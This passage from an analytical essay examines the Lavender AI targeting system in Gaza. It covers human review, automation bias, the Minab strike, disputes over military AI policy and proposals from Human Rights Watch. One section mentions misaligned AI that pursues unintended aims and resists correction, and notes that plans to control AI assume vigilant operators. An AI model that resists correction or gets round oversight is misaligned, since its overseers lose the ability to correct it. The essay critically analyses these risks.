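The evidence from the Effective Altruism Forum is less direct. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members work on catastrophic risk. In late 2023 the user tamgent asked why so few people there were discussing Gaza. One person replied that the war did not seem "very neglected or tractable", since much of the world was already watching. In a later thread, *Should EAs Focus More on the Starvation and Human Rights Crisis*, another user answered that the crisis "clearly belongs on the EA radar". Both exchanges are about the war and its humanitarian toll, so they don't show what members thought of AI targeting.

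The reply about neglect is still a serious answer to the argument from attention, because one more voice adds little when millions of people are already speaking. It is weaker for the targeting software than for the war as a whole, because AI safety organisations employ many people who understand how classifiers fail and can explain what a 10 percent error rate leaves out.

State interests and military funding are also probably bigger obstacles to regulating military AI than a lack of attention. The Center for AI Safety notes that the campaign against killer robots won wide public support in the 2010s, but that the United States and other major powers still resisted a ban. The main UN forum on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Mahon says researchers avoid the subject because armies fund them. If he is right, publishing fewer articles about extinction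 would not by itself produce more rules for armies.

### Whether anyone has to choose

Heather Ashby, a foreign policy specialist, rejects the choice. She argues in the Inkstick essay *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should deal with both kinds of risk "instead of arguing that limited resources" prevent it. The essay is not about Lavender. It shows that the two agendas overlap, since AI in nuclear command is both a military use and a possible cause of global catastrophe. But she mostly sets the first premise aside without refuting it, and a ministry with ten AI specialists still has to decide what they will work on.

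Megivern (2024), in *The era of AI-generated war crimes*, offers a more practical solution, and she does use the case. She notes that governments at the AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to build a network of safety institutes but did not address military AI, and she thinks Lavender shows why they should have. She proposes writing "meaningful human control" into the laws of war and extending the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on arms and dual-use exports, to cover more kinds of AI. On her view, people who care about AI safety should broaden their agenda, and nobody has to stop working on extinction. The summit is also better evidence for the second premise than anything in O'Connell's column, because its safety agenda left armies out, though governments may have had their own reasons for leaving them out.

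### Military AI as a route to catastrophe

Another reply is that AI in war and catastrophic risk are overlapping subjects. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argue this in a book chapter, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions of the world, within a few years at most. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will reach that level soon, because they cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They are more worried about AI in and around nuclear weapons, and describe six ways in which it could make nuclear escalation more likely. Though they work on catastrophic risk themselves, they accept part of the critics' complaint, acknowledging that researchers in the field had, with few exceptions, paid "relatively little attention" to military AI.

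In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued more broadly that AI need not be superhuman or misaligned to add to existential risk. Existing systems could make other disasters more likely by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, or by degrading the information people rely on.

Nothing in Gaza comes close to meeting the definition that Maas and his co-authors use. O'Connell multiplies the 37,000 marked people by a limit of 20 civilian deaths each and gets about three-quarters of a million, a third of Gaza's population. This is a theoretical maximum, not a death toll, and it is still below a million and confined to one territory. The definition classifies events by scale, not by how wrong they are, so under it Lavender matters to catastrophic risk only if systems like it lead to something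 larger.

Both works came out before the Lavender report, and others have since applied similar reasoning to the case. An article in the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft warns that shortening the time between spotting a threat and destroying it could cause escalation "by accident or design", and calls Israel's targeting systems "a case in point". Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes about battlefield decision support systems in general, which include Lavender. She argues that they can fail in situations their training data did not cover, that they leave commanders less time to think, and that they push rivals to adopt similar tools before anyone has tested them. Like Maas and his co-authors, she sees the greatest danger in nuclear command.

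Gaza is a weak example of escalation because escalation needs an opponent who can respond in kind, and Hamas had neither nuclear weapons nor a comparable targeting system. An error by Lavender could kill a family, but it could not trigger an automated response from Hamas. The evidence that such tools are spreading is somewhat better. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that a group of organisations said in June that AI had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In their statement, which Access Now also published, the organisations present that campaign as following Israel's example in Gaza, but acknowledge that much about AI's precise role remains unclear. This suggests that the practice is spreading among allies, but the case contains no evidence of a race in which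 rivals cut corners for fear of each other.

### What a system without goals can show about misaligned AI

Much of the fear of extinction concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend and resist correction. Lavender, as the officers describe it, produces a score. It has no plan, has no information about whether anyone acts on the score, and cannot deceive an analyst to protect itself. It is therefore almost no evidence about whether more capable systems will develop dangerous aims, and it cannot confirm the fear. O'Connell cannot use it to show that the fear is absurd either, because the great harm a simple tool can do does not rule out a much more capable system becoming dangerous for different reasons.

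The one real similarity is a familiar problem in machine learning, mentioned by Maas and his co-authors, in which a system meets its stated target in a way nobody wanted. Lavender's target was resemblance to known militants, which is only a stand-in for being one. Alignment researchers usually worry that people will fail to notice this difference, whereas the Israeli officers said they knew about it and used the system anyway.

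That makes the case more informative about the people using a system than about the system itself. Many plans for controlling advanced AI assume that its operators will want to catch its mistakes and will stop using it when they find them. The officers' testimony is a reason to doubt this. The case also shows the limits of alignment as a goal. If Woodcock and Rehak are right that the system worked as its users had configured it, better alignment with those users would have made it more useful to them without making anyone in Gaza safer.

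## What the case shows about human approval and the speed of decisions

The Israeli military and the officers who criticise it agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about how much that approval was worth. Campaigners had proposed a standard for judging this eight years before the Lavender report. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for diplomats at a UN meeting, rules out machines that apply force with no human control. It adds that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts him, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control either.

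Having a human in the loop differs from having meaningful human control. A human is in the loop whenever someone must approve the action. Meaningful control, on Roff and Moyes's account, requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology and a user who understands the aim, the technology and the context. It also requires a chance to intervene in time and people who are accountable for the result. Roff and Moyes were writing about autonomous weapons, but their point that pressing a button is not enough for control applies to any system that prompts a person to approve an attack.

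An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male passes part of this test, because he can refuse the strike before the bomb falls. But he does not learn why the software marked this man, so he has no grounds for refusing. If the officer's account is accurate, a human was in the loop but did not have meaningful control. The approval came much closer to the standard if analysts examined every target independently, as the military says its rules require.

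### What a 20-second check can catch

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour shifts. If each review took an hour, the total would be 37,000 hours, which would require about 88 officers working twelve-hour shifts for 35 days. The one-hour review is an assumption. Both calculations also assume that every name was reviewed, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

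If 1,000 people are marked, the reported error rate of 10 percent would mean that 100 of them are there by mistake. A check that only confirms the target is male can remove only women and girls. The list probably includes few of them, because the software selects people who resemble known militants, most of whom are men. Apart from the 20 seconds and the 10 percent, the figures below are assumptions.

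| Check on 1,000 names | Officer time | Mistakes removed | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 hours | 0 | 100 |
| Male or not, if 10 of the mistakes are female | 5.6 hours | 10 | 90 |
| Male or not, if 50 of the mistakes are female | 5.6 hours | 50 | 50 |
| One-hour review that finds 80 of the mistakes | 1,000 hours | 80 | 20 |

The people wrongly marked as targets who remain after the quick check are all men and boys, and spending longer confirming their sex would not reveal the mistake. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink (2024), in The Conversation's *Gaza war*, point out that people who flee their homes often give their phones to relatives. A man carrying a phone that once belonged to a militant cousin would pass the check every time.

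The officers thought this was enough because, according to Gould and her co-authors, the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct. One officer explained that with so many targets, "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it." Checking a sample is a sensible way to measure the quality of a list, but it does not show which of the unchecked names are wrong, and the officer was approving attacks on individual people.

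### How speed weakens review

The reported rise from about 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a roughly 730-fold increase. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, gave a lower estimate to the American broadcaster NPR (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*). He said that a group of 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while The Gospel and related systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times faster.

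On Mimran's figures, each target used to take at least 60 days of one officer's work. If the same 20 officers only reviewed suggestions, 100 a day in twelve-hour shifts, they could spend about 2.4 hours on each. That is a steep fall, but still more than 400 times as long as 20 seconds, so the speed of the software does not explain such a short review. The army also had to decide how many people would check the output and how quickly it wanted to strike.

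The testimony suggests that the Israeli army wanted to strike very quickly. Once software could propose targets faster than people could examine them, review became the slow step, part of the "human bottleneck" that Sariel had wanted to remove. "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets," one officer told +972. Mimran expected analysts under such pressure to find it easier to go along with the machine. Goodfriend's article in +972 Magazine connects producing targets rapidly with a need to authorise them rapidly, but an army has that need only if it intends to attack targets as fast as the software finds them.

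Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks the pressure comes from the technology as well. In another Conversation article, *Gaza war*, she argues that a system built for speed has to marginalise human agency because people think more slowly, and that it creates a sense of urgency that favours acting over waiting. Her example is Project Maven, the American military's AI targeting programme, whose users can reportedly sign off 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it. One officer described the work as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

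Those rates work out at 45 seconds a target with the software and two minutes without it. Two minutes is also short, so hurried approval did not begin with AI. Schwarz is persuasive about what an army that buys a fast system will want from it, but less so when she says that the system's logic *requires* people to give way. A commander could cap the number of targets at what the reviewers can handle and accept the inconvenience of a backlog.

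Review can also fail to improve the software. After the 2021 war, an American research group that works closely with the US and Israeli militaries found that The Gospel had plenty of data on what counted as a target but none on what analysts had rejected, because the Israeli army had not kept those records. The group's vice president told NPR he hoped the army had since fixed this. If it had not, analysts could still prevent individual mistakes by rejecting targets, but their rejections would not help the software avoid similar mistakes later.

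Officers must also judge whether an attack is proportionate. It is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Shoker and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue that decision support systems turn such judgments into numerical thresholds and predictions, which narrows what commanders consider. If the limit for a junior militant is 20 civilian deaths and the software predicts 15, the law still requires the officer to decide whether killing 15 people is excessive for what this man's death would achieve, and it might well be. An estimate is still better than a guess, and armies can use a numerical limit just to send harder cases to a senior officer. Dorsey's argument is strongest where officers treat a number below the limit as permission.

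### Whether faster analysis can protect civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue instead that analysts have more time to think when software does the searching and sorting, and that better intelligence makes strikes more precise. RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory combine several intelligence reports into a rigorous picture of a potential target. In November 2023 the Israeli military said that The Gospel allowed it to cause great damage to the enemy with "minimal harm to those not involved".

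According to Shoker and Dorsey, the US Department of Defense has published a claim that new AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97 percent during an army exercise. At that rate, an hour's work would take less than two minutes. An army could use the time saved to examine the same building more closely or to check about 30 more.

Some evidence suggests that armies prefer the second use. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, which worked on the new tools, shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. Shoker and Dorsey add that the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in the first 40 days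 of the 2026 war in Iran. That total does not show how many people would have died with slower targeting, but nobody has published good evidence that the tools reduce deaths. Shoker and Dorsey also make a legal point that is awkward for supporters: if technology makes extra precautions feasible, the law may expect an army to take them.

### Automation bias and orders to accept the output

An officer may approve a bad target because he trusts the software too much, which is called automation bias, or because his superiors have told him to accept its output. Training might correct automation bias but would do little if he was following orders.

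An officer identified as B., whose account Common Dreams also carried, said of Lavender, "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," but added that the officers later came to rely on the system. This suggests that their trust grew with use. Commanders also gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to Abraham. RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and ordinary fatigue.

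Kahn and her co-authors tested automation bias in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst.

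The main analysis covered easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 percent of these rounds and cadets in 3.9 percent, but these figures include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that the public switched to the wrong answer 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the AI had been extensively tested. But both groups rejected *correct* advice in about 45 percent of all the rounds analyzed, including those where the AI was wrong, so the cadets were better only at resisting bad advice.

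People can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's correct output. Kahn and her co-authors cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew overrode a combat system that had identified the plane correctly.

The experiment is decent evidence that people with military training do not inevitably defer to a machine, even with seconds to decide. It cannot establish that training caused the difference, since the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. It is also a poor model of the reported checks in Gaza. The participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could verify it by looking at the picture. An officer checking Lavender's list reportedly started with the machine's answer and did not look at the evidence behind it. The cadets also had no commander shouting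 for more targets, no list of thousands of names to get through, and no order to trust the AI. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that such an order would be a failure by senior officers, not automation bias.

They also comment briefly on Lavender, arguing that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. They rely on the Washington Post's investigation for this and do not examine the dispute further. But both accounts could be true. A commander who accepts a list that is 90 percent correct may see no reason to allow more than 20 seconds to check each name. If so, the short check resulted from policy, and better-trained officers would have made little difference.

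### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US forces bombed a school in Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Much of the public argument has been about whether an AI system mistook the school for a military site.

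Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the strike on the school. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that AI helped facilitate the operation, but the Department of Defense had issued no official statement by mid-July. In August, Heidy Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that the US military had confirmed using Claude, through Maven, for targeting, but that AI's part in this strike was still unclear. There is more evidence of a failure in the underlying intelligence. Analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier, but the database remained unchanged. A former target analyst said in a documentary that records went years without review, although the rules required one every three to five years.

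Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI could have made the error more dangerous even if it did not create it, because software can quickly turn an outdated entry into a target and leave less time for anyone to notice. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours, or about 52 an hour. This is plausible, but for Minab it remains an inference until investigators establish how the school got onto the target list.

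Lavender's reported errors arose differently, because the software itself inferred who might be a militant. A reviewer whose check is too narrow could miss either kind of error. Someone who checks only that a building's coordinates match the database will approve a school that the database lists as a military site, just as an officer who checks only that the target is a man will approve the wrong man. Woodcock and Dorsey want armies to keep their intelligence verified and to preserve "friction", meaning the pauses in which people can doubt a target. An extra pause would help only if the reviewer also had a newer source to consult.

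### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense became public in February 2026 and grew into an argument about who should set limits on military AI. Shoker and Dorsey, who use Lavender as one of their main examples, think the limits that leading AI companies advertise require very little. A company can refuse to support fully autonomous weapons and still supply software that recommends targets, which a person then approves in seconds.

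They say some Israeli soldiers reportedly "had" only 20 seconds to validate a target. The officer who gave that figure described how long he would normally spend, which is not quite the same as a limit imposed on him. Their argument does not depend on this difference, because a ban on weapons without human involvement would permit a 20-second approval either way.

They propose testing the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work together before an army uses the system. They also want independent audits, enough transparency for public scrutiny, and a requirement that states prove in advance that a system can operate within the law. Such testing could have exposed a check that only confirmed the target was a man, if the testers had worked under the same time limits and instructions as the officers in the field.

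Khlaaf objects that the debate over Anthropic has focused on human oversight and company red lines instead of accuracy. She argues that generative AI fabricates outputs, performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, and falls far short of the reliability long required of safety-critical systems. If Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she says, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias will weaken human oversight. She wants scrutiny to start with whether the technology works, and she holds the people who design and deploy it responsible for its failures.

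How far this is right depends on how thorough the human check is. In the example of 1,000 names, checking only that each person is a man leaves 90 of the 100 mistakes, so the system is nearly as dangerous as one with no human review. The one-hour review leaves 20, and the distinction between decision support and autonomy then matters a good deal. Khlaaf herself gives a case in which review worked. A language model used by the Israeli military misread an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list, but someone caught the error.

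Her accuracy figures are less useful. In one place she says generative AI is often around 50 percent accurate, and in another 30 to 60 percent, without saying for which military task. Models also improve quickly, and Lavender, as the officers describe it, is not generative AI. Even a more accurate system would need oversight. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. At 99 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would still contain 370 mistakes, and reviewers would have to stay alert through about 99 correct names for every wrong one.

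### What Human Rights Watch asks of states

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, uses Lavender to show how decision support can weaken human judgment. The organisation calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and calls on states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had rules to keep unreliable or unlawfully collected data out of targeting, make systems predictable and traceable, and limit the speed and number of decisions to what users can mentally handle.

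That last condition addresses the 20-second check. Human Rights Watch adds that an army should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" as an excuse for skipping precautions. The law requires armies to take only those precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, so an army might otherwise cite a lack of time as a defence. Under this reading, an army that had chosen to generate 37,000 names could not claim it had no time to examine them.

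The briefing presents the Lavender reviews as a case of automation bias, though the testimony points at least as much to permission from superiors. Unlike training, a moratorium would deal with both. Its weak point is the phrase "as the basis for", because the Israeli military already says that Lavender is never the sole basis for identifying a target and could claim to comply without changing anything. Outsiders could test that claim only if the military disclosed how long its analysts spent on each name, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected one.
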